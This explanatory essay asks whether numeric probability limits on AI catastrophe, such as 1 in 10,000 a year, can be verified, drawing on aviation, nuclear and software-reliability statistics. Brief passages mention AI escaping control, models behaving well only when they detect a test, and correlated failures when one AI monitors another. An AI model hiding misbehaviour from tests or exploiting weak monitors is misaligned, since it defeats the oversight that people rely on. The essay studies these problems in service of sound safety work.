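# Numeric Limits on Unprecedented AI Catastrophes and Whether Compliance Can Be Verified

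## What a numeric limit on an AI catastrophe says

A numeric limit on an AI catastrophe is a stated maximum probability that AI causes a defined harm over a defined period. Regulators in other industries have used such limits for decades. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, cite the US aviation standard, under which a failure that prevents an aircraft from continuing to fly and land safely should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. They and others have proposed such limits for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems of the day. They worry that these systems could help someone acquire a biological weapon or attack critical infrastructure, or could escape human control. Most of the dispute over these limits starts from the fact that there have been no AI catastrophes to count, whereas aviation's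 number can be checked against a long record of flights and crashes.

### What 1 in 10,000 a year permits

One possible limit requires the chance that AI kills at least a tenth of humanity to stay below 1 in 10,000 a year. A tenth of humanity is about 800 million people, so a risk exactly at the limit means at least 80,000 expected deaths a year. This is a long-run average. In nearly every year AI would kill nobody in this way, but about once every 10,000 years it would kill at least 800 million people.

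The 80,000 figure is also a minimum, because the definition sets no upper bound on deaths. If every such catastrophe would kill everyone, the same limit would permit 800,000 expected deaths a year. The limit does not cover an accident that kills 5% of humanity. Over a century spent at the limit, the chance of a catastrophe is about 1 in 100.

The AI limit of 1 in 10,000 a year is less cautious than it sounds. It allows each person a chance of death of at least 1 in 100,000 a year, while Koessler and colleagues report that many regulators use 1 in a million for individuals. For accidents that kill 1,000 people, they cite a survey in which the probabilities that regulators accept range from 1 in a million a year down to 1 in 100 billion. The AI limit accepts an event about 800,000 times deadlier at 100 times the highest of those probabilities. The comparison is rough, because many of the older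 limits cover a single plant or activity and the AI limit covers the whole world. AI may also bring benefits that no other industry can match.

A limit's scope matters as much as its number. Koessler and colleagues point out that a limit on a narrow set of scenarios should be lower than a limit on all scenarios together. US rocket-launch rules once set a separate limit of 30 in a million for each of three dangers (debris, toxic release and blast). Regulators later replaced these with a single limit of 1 in 10,000 for all three, which is about the same total. The period a limit covers also matters. A 12-month period suits the business year, but building a biological weapon can take longer.

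### The limit, the estimate and the claim

Suppose a company announces that its risk is 1 in 50,000 a year and that it therefore complies with the limit. The company has estimated its risk and claimed that the estimate is below the limit. The limit was set separately and may be too lax even if the estimate is exactly right.

The claim that a company complies with a numeric limit can mean that its estimated risk is within the limit, or that the risk itself is. Koessler and colleagues define these limits as limits on *estimated* risk. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes a level of risk that "should not be exceeded", which sounds like a limit on the risk itself. A company with a careless method could underestimate its risk, and so meet the first kind of limit while breaking the second. Whether the risk exists apart from somebody's estimate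 of it depends on what kind of probability is meant.

### Frequency and credence

One kind of probability is a frequency, meaning how often something happens over many comparable cases, such as heads in 10,000 tosses of a fair coin. The aviation limit is a frequency, which Campos and colleagues convert to one catastrophic failure per 114,155 plane-years. If 20,000 aircraft flew round the clock, a regulator would expect about one such failure every six years and could notice if there were five in that time.

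Once a coin has been tossed and covered with a hand, a long run of tosses has no bearing on which side is up, but "one half" is still the sensible probability for heads. That number is a credence, a degree of belief expressed as a probability. Credences also apply to one-off events. In June 1969 nobody had landed on the Moon, so Moon landings had no success rate, but an engineer who knew the test flights could reasonably think success more likely than failure. That belief was based partly on the records of engines and guidance computers, but it was still not a frequency.

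An AI catastrophe next year is an event of the Moon-landing type. Two informed people can hold different credences in it without either of them misreporting a measurement. A credence also need not describe a fixed property of the world, like the bias of a die. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, rejects the idea of AI as a roll of cosmic dice with a set probability of disaster, because the choices of developers and governments change the risk (Amodei 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). This is a fair objection to a fixed chance, but a credence can take those choices into account and should change when people make them.

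Bayes' rule governs how a credence should move when evidence arrives. It is simplest in terms of odds, where a probability of 1 in 1,000 becomes odds of 1 to 999:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if one hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the rival hypothesis is true. Say the limit is 1 in 10,000 and an analyst puts the chance of a catastrophe next year at 1 in 1,000. Developers then run a new test for hidden sabotage on every leading model, and all of them pass. The analyst thinks this result had an 80% chance if no catastrophe is coming and a 16% chance if one is, since a dangerous model might fool the test. The likelihood ratio is 16/80, or 1/5, so the odds of a catastrophe fall from 1:999 to 1:4,995. That is a probability of about 1 in 5,000, still twice the limit. To reach the limit, the analyst would need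 a test that all the models had only an 8% chance of passing if a catastrophe was coming.

All the inputs, including the 80% and the 16%, are the analyst's own probability judgments. Bayes' rule only determines how to combine them. A colleague with a prior of 1 in 100,000 would have been within the limit before the test.

### Probability limits and capability thresholds

AI companies already use a different type of threshold, the capability threshold, which is a level of model ability at which extra safeguards become due. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary safety framework, has one for systems that could significantly help people with basic technical training make and use chemical or biological weapons with catastrophic potential. Testers can look for that ability in a model, but the probability of a catastrophe also depends on things outside the model, such as how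 many people want to misuse it and how well society has prepared. The same ability could therefore mean a very different probability of catastrophe from one year to another.

A risk model breaks a harm into steps or factors whose values combine into a risk estimate. With such a model, a company can work backwards from the limit to the level of AI ability at which the estimate would cross it. Campos and colleagues pair each measurable sign of danger with a measurable standard for safeguards, so that the limit and the danger level together determine the minimum safeguard. They suggest, for example, asking a panel of experts which hacking tasks an AI would have to master to raise a crime group's odds of planting malware in an S&P 500 company by 10 percentage points.

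Both groups of authors want regulators to set the number eventually and companies to start now, but they differ on how much should depend on it. Koessler and colleagues want companies to use risk limits to help choose capability thresholds, then rely mainly on those thresholds when deciding what to build and release. Because risk estimates are still unreliable, they think a breach of the limit should prompt something like a notice to the board or an extra round of testing, but should not settle the decision alone. Campos and colleagues are stricter. They want the limit stated as a probability and a severity per unit of time or, where severity is hard to measure, as a probability attached to a described scenario. Their example is a chance of no more than 10% a year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. Under their proposal, a company that cannot reach the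 safeguards its limit implies must stop development until it can.

For *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025), Schuett, Choi and colleagues invited 379 experts in late 2024 to respond to 98 statements, and 166 did. Participants generally agreed that outsiders should be able to verify a threshold, and that reliable methods for estimating AI risk are lacking. Without such methods, a probability limit is hard for outsiders to verify.

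### What current rules contain

None of the main rules for frontier AI sets a maximum probability of catastrophe.

The European Union's rules come closest to the wording of a numeric limit. Its AI Act calls for measures that take account of the severity and probability of risks. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) is a voluntary code that developers can sign to show that they meet the Act. Signatories commit to state in advance what level of "systemic risk" they accept and to decide on that basis whether to go ahead with a model, but the Code does not set that level. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, explains that providers sort risks into measurable tiers based on model capabilities and decide for themselves which tier is acceptable. Two signatories could therefore accept very different chances of the same disaster and both comply with the Code.

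California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, sets numeric thresholds for the size of a catastrophe but not for its likelihood. It counts a risk as catastrophic if it is "foreseeable and material" and a single incident could involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The law requires developers to publish a safety framework, protect whistleblowers and report critical incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, has no probability limit either. "New York RAISE Act" (The Paypers, November 2026) lists similar duties for large developers: they must publish frameworks and report incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. Both laws resemble company practice because, according to the Centre for the Governance of AI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, frameworks like Anthropic's served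 as a foundation for them and for the EU Act.

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, effective July 8, 2026, lists capability thresholds and the argument a developer should be able to make at each one, for instance a "strong argument" that its AI systems will not commit sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely. The policy gives a precise number for one threshold, but that number measures the pace of AI progress, not the probability of a catastrophe. Anthropic will treat the threshold for AI that speeds up AI research as met if, among other conditions, the pace of progress doubles, so that a year that would normally bring a ninefold gain in effective computing brings a gain of about 81-fold.

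Anthropic also publishes Risk Reports every three to six months. Anthropic (2026) says they "quantify risk", but Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), issued in August, gives its main conclusions in words. It rates expected harm from known misalignment as "low" and severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has detected as "very unlikely". Misalignment means that a model pursues goals its developers did not intend. A security blogger's summary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), notes that the rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings had risen from "very low" to "low". Readers cannot tell whether that means the risk doubled or rose a hundredfold, or whether either rating is above or below 1 in 10,000.

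A company can cross a capability threshold while the risk from its models remains low. That autumn, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), by a non-profit that evaluates AI models, agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed an early-warning threshold for automated research. Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) reports that days later Anthropic told investors it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated research, based on what it expected of future models. If the threshold were instead a limit on the probability of catastrophe, a company that said it had crossed it would be admitting that the risk was too high.

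Other developers seem to be in the same position. Campos and colleagues wrote in 2025 that no AI developer explicitly set a risk tolerance of the kind they describe. An April 2026 review by Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, found that companies' criteria for acceptable risk still rest mostly on capability thresholds. OpenAI's 2023 framework used the term "risk thresholds" for levels of model ability, so the label can mislead. According to the industry's Frontier Model Forum, in *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), companies use capability thresholds because abilities are easier to measure, while a probability limit would need historical data and well-understood failure modes that AI lacks.

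### Three views of the number

Some critics argue that a limit like 1 in 10,000 is meaningless because nothing could refute a company's claim to have met it. A year without a catastrophe is likely whether the company's risk is 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 100. If a catastrophe does happen, the company can reply that rare events sometimes occur.

Another objection is that the number is an expert's opinion made to look precise, and that the expert may have a product to release. Koessler and colleagues share this worry to a degree. They warn that companies could exploit the subjectivity of risk estimates to get the results they want, with "an added veneer of plausibility". On this view, calling a risk "low" at least makes it clear that the rating is an opinion.

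Defenders of numeric limits interpret the number in two ways. Some treat it as a calibrated credence, meaning a degree of belief from a forecaster whose stated probabilities match how often the forecast events happen. A forecaster whose 1-in-10 events happen about one time in ten has earned some trust on questions that nobody can score. Others treat the number as a commitment. Campos and colleagues define risk tolerance as a level that developers "commit to not overshoot". On this reading, before the company knows its own risk estimate, it makes a promise about what it will do if that estimate exceeds the limit.

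## Working out what years without a catastrophe can show

Ten years without a catastrophe are almost no evidence that the risk from AI is within a limit of 1 in 10,000 a year. Critics who call such a limit empty are right that these years show little, but they are wrong about catastrophes, because even one would be strong evidence that the risk was above the limit.

### The rule of three

Suppose AI has the same probability p of causing a catastrophe every year, and what happens in one year does not affect the next. The chance of one clean year is 1 − p, and the chance of T clean years in a row is (1 − p)^T. Statisticians usually bound p by excluding every value that would have given such a record less than a 5% chance. The upper bound is therefore the value of p for which

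(1 − p)^T = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives T × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, and ln 0.05 is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the upper bound on p is about 3/T. Statisticians call this the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons reporting a series of operations with no deaths. A surgeon with 300 operations and no deaths can exclude only death rates above 1%.

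Eypasch and colleagues give the rule of three for more than 30 cases, so ten years is too few for it. The rule gives an upper bound of 30%, while the exact equation gives 26%. Ten years without a catastrophe therefore exclude only yearly probabilities above 26%, about 2,600 times the limit of 1 in 10,000. A century without one would lower the bound to 3%. Showing that the limit is met would take about 30,000 years without a catastrophe, roughly six times the length of recorded history.

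The 5% in this method is the chance of seeing no catastrophes over the period if the risk were exactly at the bound. It does not mean there is a 95% chance that the true risk is below 26%. Estimating that probability requires Bayes' rule and a prior belief about the risk.

### One catastrophe against ten clean years

Ten years without a catastrophe would do little to distinguish a yearly risk of 1 in 10,000 from one of 1 in 100. The chance of ten such years is 99.9% at the lower risk and 90.4% at the higher one, which gives a likelihood ratio of about 1.1. An analyst who began by thinking the two risks equally likely would now give the lower one a probability of 52.5%. A catastrophe in any one year is 100 times more probable at the higher risk, so it would reduce that probability to about 1%. It would take about 460 years without a catastrophe to cancel the effect of that one event.

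The contrast holds for other levels of risk:

| Rival yearly risk | Ten clean years favour 1 in 10,000 by | 100 clean years favour 1 in 10,000 by | One catastrophe favours the rival by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 2.9 to 1 | 37,000 to 1 | 1,000 to 1 |
| 1 in 100 | 1.1 to 1 | 2.7 to 1 | 100 to 1 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.01 to 1 | 1.09 to 1 | 10 to 1 |

After a catastrophe, a company could say that rare events sometimes occur. Someone who had started with odds of 1,000 to 1 in favour of the lower figure could say so in good faith, because the odds would still be 10 to 1 after one catastrophe. After a second they would be 1 to 10. Catastrophes can therefore reduce the limit's credibility by a known amount, which is more than the critics concede, but this evidence arrives only after at least 800 million deaths. Regulators who want to learn sooner have to look at lesser events.

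### How much depends on the starting opinion

The true risk could take any value in a range, not just one of two. The analyst therefore needs a starting opinion about how likely each value is, which statisticians call a prior. When the record contains no events, the choice of prior strongly affects the estimate.

*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) compares two estimates of the risk from a new contrast agent, a substance that makes medical scans clearer. An older agent caused a serious reaction in about 15 patients in 10,000, and the new one has caused none in 167 patients. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 1.8% for the new agent, twelve times the old rate. An analyst who expects the new agent to resemble the old one, and is 95% sure that its rate is below 0.75%, gets an upper bound of 0.11% from the same 167 patients. The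 sixteenfold gap comes from what the analyst knew about the old agent, but AI has no predecessor with a measured rate of catastrophe.

Using a prior meant to express ignorance does not solve the problem either. Winkler and colleagues compare several such priors and find that, after ten trials without an event, the upper bounds on its probability range from 24% down to almost zero. A company free to choose its own prior could report a very low bound after ten years without a catastrophe and still be applying the formula correctly.

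Regulators who take the highest plausible figure as a precaution can find that it backfires. Smith's newborn daughter was the first baby to test positive in an experimental screening programme, after about 13,000 correct negatives. The rule of three gave an upper limit of 3 in 13,000 for the false-positive rate. Using that limit, the chance that she had the disorder was 1.8%, but using the best estimate of the rate, it was 5.3%. Similarly, if an AI monitor has never raised a false alarm and its operators assume the highest plausible false-alarm rate, they could be too ready to dismiss its first real alarm.

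### When nobody is left to count

The limit also covers catastrophes that kill everyone. Nobody could compare the record with the limit after extinction, so no observed event could count against a claim about extinction risk.

Some authors argue that survivors should also distrust their own clean record, because nobody would be left to observe a record that included extinction. Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, wrote that Earth's long survival gives "a false sense of security" about events that would destroy it. To avoid this problem, they used the ages of planets and Earth's relatively late formation, and concluded with 99.9% confidence that such events from outside causes happen less than once in a billion years.

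*Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) quantifies the bias. Suppose a supervolcano had a 50% chance of erupting during some past period, and humanity had a 10% chance of surviving if it did. Out of 100 such worlds, 50 have an eruption, and people survive in only five of those. That leaves 55 worlds with people, five of which had an eruption. Survivors would estimate the chance of an eruption at 1 in 11 when it was really 1 in 2, an underestimate by a factor of 5.5. The factor grows without limit as the chance of surviving falls toward zero. For events certain to kill everyone, the paper concludes that "we should have no confidence in historically based probability estimates". It is mainly about natural hazards, but it also criticises physicists who had argued that particle colliders must be safe because Earth has survived billions of years of cosmic rays.

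Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, replies that this leaves out what survival itself shows. Suppose people have lived through n periods with k eruptions. Each period has a probability p of an eruption, and people survive each eruption with probability q. The probability of that history is proportional to

p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k) × q^k

The factor q^k does not depend on p, so it does not affect which value of p best fits the history. That value is k/n, the historical frequency, just as it would be if the eruptions had been harmless.

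The factor of 5.5 appears only if survival is treated as given and not as evidence. Survivors in worlds where the real chance of an eruption is 1 in 2 per period typically see eruptions in 1 period out of 11, but such worlds seldom have survivors for long. After 20 periods, people would still be alive in about 1 in 160,000 of them, compared with about 18% of worlds where the real chance is 1 in 11. This difference in survival cancels the effect of survivors seeing fewer eruptions.

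Thomas adds an observer on Mars, who would have lived to see Earth's extinction had it happened. The Martian can count Earth's survival as evidence of a low rate, and Thomas argues that people on Earth can too, because they have the same geological facts. Applied to Tegmark and Bostrom's own model, this approach gives an average of at least 4.5 billion years between disasters, a stronger bound than the 2.5 billion their method gave at the same confidence level. Thomas acknowledges that the argument relies on a disputed view about how to reason when the number of observers itself depends on chance. *A Pin and a Balloon* accepts the bias but estimates that it shortens Earth's likely habitable future by a factor of only 10 to 100, which still leaves millions of years. It mainly warns that a natural catastrophe may be overdue and that a small human action could trigger it.

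The reply looks right on the evidence people actually have, but for AI the dispute hardly matters. Ten years without a catastrophe favour an annual risk of 1 in 10,000 over 1 in 100 by 1.1 to 1 if they count in full, and favour neither if they count for nothing. Both sides accept a much more serious problem, which is that no one could refute a risk estimate after extinction.

### What software engineers found in 1993

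Aviation engineers had faced a version of this problem by the early 1990s, when computers were taking over critical functions in aircraft that had to meet the one-in-a-billion limit. Software fails when an unusual input exposes a design mistake rather than from wear, so its makers cannot calculate its reliability from the known lifetimes of its parts.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked what a failure-free test proves. They assumed that failures arrive at a constant but unknown rate λ, so that the chance of surviving a further time t is e^(−λt). After a clean run of length t₀, each possible rate becomes more or less credible in proportion to e^(−λt₀). If every rate was equally credible at the start, averaging over all of them gives

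chance of no failure in the next t = t₀ / (t₀ + t)

Setting t equal to t₀ gives one half, so this observer should expect only an even chance that a system will run without failure for as long again as it already has. For AI, ten years without a catastrophe would give an even chance of ten more, and a 1 in 11 chance of catastrophe in the next year, which is about 900 times the limit.

Few people would accept 1 in 11, and Littlewood and Strigini themselves call the starting assumption unrealistic. They include prior knowledge in a fuller formula, and in its simplest case that knowledge works like b extra clean years:

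chance of no failure in the next t = (b + t₀) / (b + t₀ + t)

Estimating next year's risk at 1 in 10,000 after ten real years without a catastrophe requires b to be about 9,990. Almost all the support for that estimate would then come from outside the ten-year record. In the paper's example, software has run for 1,000 hours without failing and needs an even chance of lasting a million. In the paper's most favourable case, an observer would have to believe before the test that the chance was already 46%.

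Butler and Finelli of NASA reached a similar conclusion the same year in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They considered a system whose chance of failure on a ten-hour flight must be no more than one in a billion. Waiting for a single failure would take over a million years when testing one copy, and 114 years when testing 10,000.

Finding and fixing faults does not shorten the wait by much. The worst faults tend to show up first, so each later fault takes longer to find, and fixing it improves the system less. Butler and Finelli fitted this pattern to six test programs and projected that it would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years to remove the last bug that had to be fixed. A repair can also add a new fault, and only another long run without failures could rule that out.

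Littlewood and Strigini also considered a developer's record with earlier products. If a method has succeeded in all n attempts so far, and nothing else is known about it, the chance that the next attempt succeeds is (n + 1)/(n + 2). For a developer whose first ten models were all safe, the chance that the next one is unsafe would be about 8%. Even this estimate assumes that the new model resembles the old ones and that the first ten are known to be safe.

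They saw two ways around this problem. A regulator can approve a system on other grounds, as civil aviation did when it required good software development practice but set no failure probability. Or engineers can design the surrounding system so that the software doesn't have to be so reliable. Guidance for the UK nuclear industry, for instance, did not let designers assume that safety-critical software would fail less than once in every 10,000 times it was needed, which pushed them towards separate backup systems. Today's capability thresholds resemble the first approach, because they set conditions on a developer's safeguards without proving that the remaining risk is below a given number.

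Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, revisited the argument and stood by its main message. They wrote that faster computers had made very long simulated tests practical, but that the doubt had shifted to whether the test equipment and the means of judging answers correct could be trusted. Requirements had also become stricter, with the protection system of a proposed British reactor needing a failure probability 100 times lower than its predecessor's 20 years earlier.

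They would now stress confidence in a claim as well as the claim itself, since doubts about the assumptions and the evidence never vanish. They also denied having set a universal limit on what engineers can demonstrate, such as the 1 in 10,000 that others attributed to them. The limit, they said, depends on the system and the evidence available for it. They still favoured probabilities, and saw it as a benefit of the method that a calculation can show, before a system goes into use, that there are few grounds for confidence.

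### Why aviation can use a number it cannot confirm in advance

A rate of one failure in a billion hours can have visible consequences, though it sounds as remote as anything proposed for AI. Littlewood and Strigini note that, at this rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have a chance of about 0.1 of at least one failure over a 30-year life. That corresponds to about 100 million flight-hours, or nine hours a day for each aircraft.

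If the true rate were 100 times worse than required, the same fleet would expect ten failures, and the chance of seeing none would be about 1 in 22,000. Investigators would probably see the first failure within a few years and could ground the remaining aircraft. But 30 years without a failure would not confirm that the aircraft met the requirement, because the rule of three would exclude only rates above 3 in 100 million hours, 30 times the required rate. Confirming it would take about 17 years without a failure from 20,000 aircraft flying round the clock.

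If AI ran for the same 30 years with a 1 in 100 chance of catastrophe each year, also 100 times its limit, the chance of no catastrophe would be 74%. An aviation regulator would almost certainly discover a breach of that size, while an AI regulator would probably see nothing wrong.

Aviation has thousands of similar aircraft, whereas the AI limit applies to a single world. Nuclear reactors and Space Shuttle flights were also numerous enough for engineers to compare accidents with earlier estimates. Copies of an AI model, or conversations with it, could be counted like flights, but more use creates more opportunities for harm as well as more evidence. If a model has had a billion conversations without a catastrophe, the rule of three caps the risk at three in a billion conversations. Over the next billion conversations, that cap would still allow three catastrophes.

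Aircraft designs also stay much the same for decades, while AI developers replace their leading models several times a year and give them wider access to other systems. A failure record applies to one product in one setting, and Littlewood and Strigini point out that nobody has a convincing measure of how similar two programs are. Ten years without a catastrophe would mostly be a record of models weaker than the one about to be released. If only the newest model has the ability to cause a catastrophe, no model with that ability was in use during the earlier years. A clean record would also show little about a model's later conduct if the model behaved well only because it had detected a test or had not yet had an opportunity to do harm.

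The last difference is whether failures are independent, meaning that one failure doesn't make another more likely. Butler and Finelli explain how much this assumption can affect an estimate. Suppose three programs, written by separate teams, vote on every decision, and each has a one-in-a-million chance of error per decision. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least two err together is about 3 in a trillion. At one decision a second, the chance of a system failure in an hour is then about 1 in 100 million. If the errors tend to coincide, that hourly chance could be as high as about 1 in 100.

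In an experiment by Knight and Leveson, 27 versions of one program each processed a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than independence would predict. Showing that errors are independent in a highly reliable system is much harder, because nobody can run it long enough to see them coincide. In one of Butler and Finelli's examples, joint errors are 1,000 times more common than independence implies, and a test lasting 100 years would still most likely miss them. They conclude that experiments can show that an assumption about joint failures is wrong, but cannot confirm a correct one when failure rates are this low.

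The same difficulty arises when developers use one AI model to monitor another. If each misses a danger one time in 100, a developer might multiply the two rates and claim 1 in 10,000. But models with similar training data and methods may miss the same things, in which case the second check adds little and the true figure stays near 1 in 100. A fault common to every copy of a model could also take effect everywhere at once, before anyone could act on a warning, whereas the first crash of an aircraft can warn the operators of every other aircraft of the same type.

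## Deciding what kind of claim the number makes

A record without catastrophes shows so little about a risk of 1 in 10,000 a year that some critics call such a number meaningless. Whether they are right depends on what a company means when it says the chance of a catastrophe is below the limit. It could be describing how often catastrophes happen, what somebody believes, or the result of a calculation.

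### The charge of emptiness

In 1662 the London merchant John Graunt calculated from parish death records that about 36 of every 100 children born in the city died before the age of six. If he had doubled the figure by mistake, anyone could have found the error by redoing the sums from the same records. In *Not Even Wrong*, Cosmos Institute contrasts Graunt's figure with "P(doom)", the nickname for the probability that AI wipes out humanity. If someone puts P(doom) at 30%, neither survival nor extinction would show that the number was wrong, because a 30% chance allows for both.

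Cosmos Institute argues that a probability normally comes from a group of similar cases, and that nobody can say which group an AI catastrophe belongs to. It could count as a new technology going wrong, a disaster for a whole species or a change in the nature of intelligence, and the estimate would differ depending on the group chosen. An estimator can also move from 5% to 7.5% by swapping one causal story for another, without contradicting any observation. No market makes people lose money for a wrong P(doom), as bookmakers and insurers do when they misjudge the odds.

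Critics usually direct the charge of unfalsifiability at people who think the risk is high. *Why They Disagree*, a 2025 study of opinions about AI risk, reconstructs the argument of the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, who dismisses claims without testable hypotheses as religious speculation and demands extraordinary proof that AI could destroy humanity. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) object to the view of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares that superintelligent AI built with current methods would kill everyone. They write that a theory is "functionally unfalsifiable" if it makes no testable predictions about earlier AI systems.

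But the charge of emptiness applies equally to people who think the risk is low. If no observation bears on whether AI will cause a catastrophe, then none supports 1 in 50,000 over 1 in 2, and Andreessen's own figure, which Cosmos Institute gives as 0%, would be as empty as the rest. Barnett and colleagues do offer evidence that the danger is modest. They point out that millions of people use AI every day and rarely catch it plotting, and that language models became much easier to control between GPT-1 and GPT-5. Anyone who finds that evidence relevant accepts that observations can bear on the probability, and so rejects the strict charge.

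### No probability forbids any run of outcomes

Anyone who rejects the AI limit because of the strict charge must also reject much of physics, as well as aviation's limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight-hours. Karl Popper, the philosopher who proposed that a scientific claim must be open to refutation, noticed in 1934 that probability statements fail this test. If a coin is fair, the chance of 1,000 heads in a row is about 1 in 10^301. That is tiny but above zero, so 1,000 heads would not contradict the statement that the coin is fair. In the same way, ten crashes tomorrow would not contradict the aviation limit.

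Popper's remedy was a rule of conduct that scientists should not attribute a reproducible effect to an accumulation of accidents. According to physics, there is a tiny positive probability that all the air molecules in a room will drift into one half by chance. An experimenter who saw this once and could not repeat it would have learned nothing definite and might suspect the instruments. If it happened every time, Popper's rule would require the experimenter to give up the probability estimate.

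The rule needs a cut-off for how improbable is too improbable, but Popper argued that its exact value hardly matters when there are enough cases. Suppose a statistician tosses a coin a million times and will stop calling it fair if the share of heads is so far from 50% that a fair coin would stray that far in only 1 in 10,000 such experiments. The share can then differ from 50% by up to 0.19 percentage points. With a cut-off of 1 in a million, it can differ by up to 0.24 points, so statisticians using either cut-off would agree about almost every coin.

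With one world and one outcome a year, whether an outcome refutes the claim depends entirely on the cut-off. Under Popper's rule, a single AI catastrophe would not refute a claim of 1 in 10,000, because nobody could reproduce the catastrophe.

An older idea does apply to single events. *From Cournot's Principle to Market Efficiency* (Shafer, 2006) traces the history of Cournot's principle, named after the 19th-century mathematician Augustin Cournot, which holds that an event of very small probability will not happen if someone has singled it out in advance. The event must be singled out because improbable things happen all the time. Some lottery ticket always wins, but nobody can name it beforehand. Mathematicians such as Émile Borel and Paul Lévy held that probability theory connects to the world only by ruling out events in this way.

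To treat a small probability as a prediction that an event won't happen, one has to decide how small is small enough. In 1777 the French naturalist Buffon treated a probability of 9,999 in 10,000 as moral certainty, which happens to match the AI limit of a 1 in 10,000 chance of catastrophe per year. By his standard, a company that claims to be within the limit is predicting that no catastrophe will happen this year, and one catastrophe would refute the claim. Borel set the threshold for human affairs at 1 in a million, so by his standard one catastrophe would not refute a claim of 1 in 50,000.

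Even with Buffon's generous cut-off, the principle can be used to refute a company's claim but not to confirm it in any useful time. It would take more than 900 years without a catastrophe to rule out even a yearly risk of 1 in 100.

Mathematicians used repetition to connect Cournot's principle to ordinary measurement. In a long enough series of independent trials, a large gap between an event's frequency and its probability is very improbable, so the principle rules it out, and the frequency can serve as an estimate of the probability. Some mathematicians, including Maurice Fréchet, who named the principle, preferred a weaker version that has no bearing on a single year, because it holds only that events of small probability happen rarely over repeated trials.

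### Questions that science can ask but not answer

Regulators faced this difficulty long before AI. In *Science and Trans-Science*, the physicist Alvin Weinberg (1972) proposed the word "trans-scientific" for questions of fact that people can ask in scientific terms but that science cannot answer. One of his examples was whether a small dose of X-rays, about the yearly amount that standard-setting bodies then accepted for the public, raises the mutation rate in mice by half a percent. An experiment would need about 8 billion mice to answer that with 95% confidence.

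Another example was the chance of a catastrophic reactor accident. Engineers calculated it by listing the ways parts could fail and combining the known failure rates. They arrived at figures such as 1 in 10 million per reactor per year. Weinberg thought such calculations "obviously suspect" because the result was so small and nobody could prove the list was complete. Checking the figure directly would mean building something like 1,000 reactors and running them for 10,000 years.

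*Minerva*, which published the paper, also printed a reply from a correspondent who found the idea useful but thought Weinberg had mixed two kinds of question. Some are inherently beyond the institutions of science, while others are out of reach only because of the current state of knowledge.

The reactor question turned out to be partly of the second kind. In a later essay, *Science and Its Limits*, Weinberg noted that reactors of the most common type had run for about 1,500 reactor-years since the Three Mile Island accident of 1979 without another core melt. If the risk had been 1 in 1,000 per reactor-year, as one expert had suggested, there would have been only a 22% chance of going that long without one. Several hundred reactors were operating, so each year added hundreds of reactor-years of evidence.

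The yearly chance that AI kills a tenth of humanity is closer to the first kind, at least if we try to estimate it by counting past events. Each year adds only one year of data, and more money can't speed that up. But many narrower questions are unanswered only for now, such as whether a model that behaves well in tests also behaves well when nobody is testing it, so a company that calls the whole matter unknowable is claiming too much.

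For trans-scientific questions, Weinberg recommended settling whatever science could settle and debating the rest in a formal hearing. In the United States, a company that wanted to build a reactor had to go before a licensing board, where opponents could cross-examine it. The board had to find "reasonable assurance" of safety, which is a judgement about the case before it rather than a measurement of the accident rate. Weinberg acknowledged one lawyer's complaint that the public's representatives usually knew less than the applicant. This imbalance would be severe for AI, because developers know far more about their own models than outsiders do.

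### Probability as willingness to bet

In the 1930s, the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti defined a person's probability for an event as the price, as a fraction of the payout, at which that person would be willing either to buy or to sell a bet on it. He denied that probability is a property of the world that people try to measure. If a ticket pays $10,000 in the event that AI causes a catastrophe next year, someone who gives that event a probability of 1 in 10,000 should think $1 a fair price for the ticket, and should be ready to buy it for less or sell it for more.

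On this account, a credence can be faulty even if no catastrophe occurs. Suppose a company's report puts the risk at 1 in 10,000 for each of the next ten years, but at 1 in 100 for the decade as a whole. Imagine tickets that pay $10,000 if the first catastrophe happens in the period they cover. At the company's own odds, an outsider could buy a one-year ticket from it for each of the ten years at $1 each, and sell it a ten-year ticket for $100. The payouts would cancel, so the outsider would keep $90 whatever happened. De Finetti showed that people are safe from such guaranteed losses only if their probabilities obey the rules of probability. A regulator could run this check on a published risk report in an afternoon.

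But a company can be consistent and still put the risk a thousand times too low. In a 2026 article, Shafer proposes a tougher test, which is whether an opponent who bets against a forecaster at the forecaster's own odds can multiply a small stake. Someone who thinks 1 in 10,000 is too low and bets on a catastrophe each year loses the stake in every year without one and wins 10,000 times the stake in the year it happens. Bets on the company's shorter-term forecasts would pay out sooner, but a good record on those may not carry over to catastrophes.

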